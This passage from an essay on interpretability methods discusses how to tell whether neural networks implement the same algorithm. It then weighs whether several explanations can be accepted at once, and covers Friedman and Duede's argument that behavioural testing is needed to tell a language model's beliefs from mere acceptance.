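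Finding that many circuits share a mechanism also doesn't show which algorithm the mechanism follows. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* groups algorithms by counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, the method makes variants of each by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, then checks whether each network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If they are about equally close to both, the networks count as equivalent.

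The researchers tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. The equivalence score was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method separated procedures that have the same extension.

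The paper's method relies on assumptions that the theorem calls into question. It measures similarity by how well a linear map relates two sets of representations, so it also assumes linear encoding. It requires knowing which components are irrelevant, which for a trained language model means finding a circuit first. Its conclusion also depends on how much detail one uses to describe an algorithm. The paper avoids a definition that is independent of that choice because such a definition leads to absurd results.

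### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motions in terms of different quantities and make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network might likewise use any explanation that works.

This attitude has already appeared in a dispute about interchange interventions. Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap can activate "dormant pathways", routes through the network that ordinary runs don't use, and so give a false picture of how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people can still use the resulting explanation to predict what the network will do and to manipulate it.

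Quine took a similar view of numbers, holding that if several kinds of object can serve as the numbers, we can choose any of them. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the network contains one concept and not another. If two explanations of the XOR network work equally well, we have no grounds for saying that the network computes "p or q" as an intermediate step.

The control that some explanations offer can also be weak evidence for them. With the map from the theorem, an experimenter can make the network produce whatever the algorithm predicts, but only because the map already computes the prediction, so the network's own variables aren't needed. Control is better evidence when the map is simple and the network does most of the computation after the swap.

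Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter standards for those who want a unique explanation, though they doubt that one is always achievable. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. This standard would count against explanations of the equality circuit that ignore how little d₁ does.

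### Observing behaviour in more contexts

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are "too fragile" to settle by themselves whether a language model has beliefs, desires or intentions. They do not discuss causal abstraction, but they make a similar complaint, that several hypotheses fit the same internal evidence.

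Researchers who look for beliefs usually start with a list of conditions. A belief-like state should mostly be accurate, fit with other such states, occur across many subjects and guide what the model does. Friedman and Duede point out that mere acceptance could meet these conditions too. To accept something is to treat it as settled when acting, whether or not one believes it. A cautious builder who believes a beam is probably fine might still accept that it is weak and add a support.

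A belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes. The builder, for example, might not bother with the support for a garden shed. To find out which of the two states a model has, researchers must therefore change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does. Friedman and Duede think current probes are much too coarse to make this distinction.

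Friedman and Duede find the same ambiguity in evidence about intentions. In one experiment, a model writing a couplet had settled on one rhyme, but a second possible rhyme still influenced the words leading up to it. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model was not committed to its choice in the way an intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that people who plan well also keep a second option open.

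Their remedy is severe behavioural testing, which uses tests that a false hypothesis would probably fail, across a wide range of conditions. For a language model, the conditions include different kinds of prompt, different tools and different amounts of earlier conversation. They support the approach with research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Scientists had studied the fish's nervous system using signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produces much more localised signals. Using signals of that kind, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed in the earlier experiments.

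The example supports the conclusion that behaviour can show researchers what to look for inside a system. It doesn't show that they can do without looking inside, and Friedman and Duede don't claim this. They expect important results from internal methods, but think these will make up less than half of a full account.

Their remedy works well for concepts such as belief and acceptance, because a researcher can set up a situation in which the two lead to different behaviour. It works less well for claims about procedure, since varying the prompts would not show whether a model finds parity by flipping a bit or by counting.
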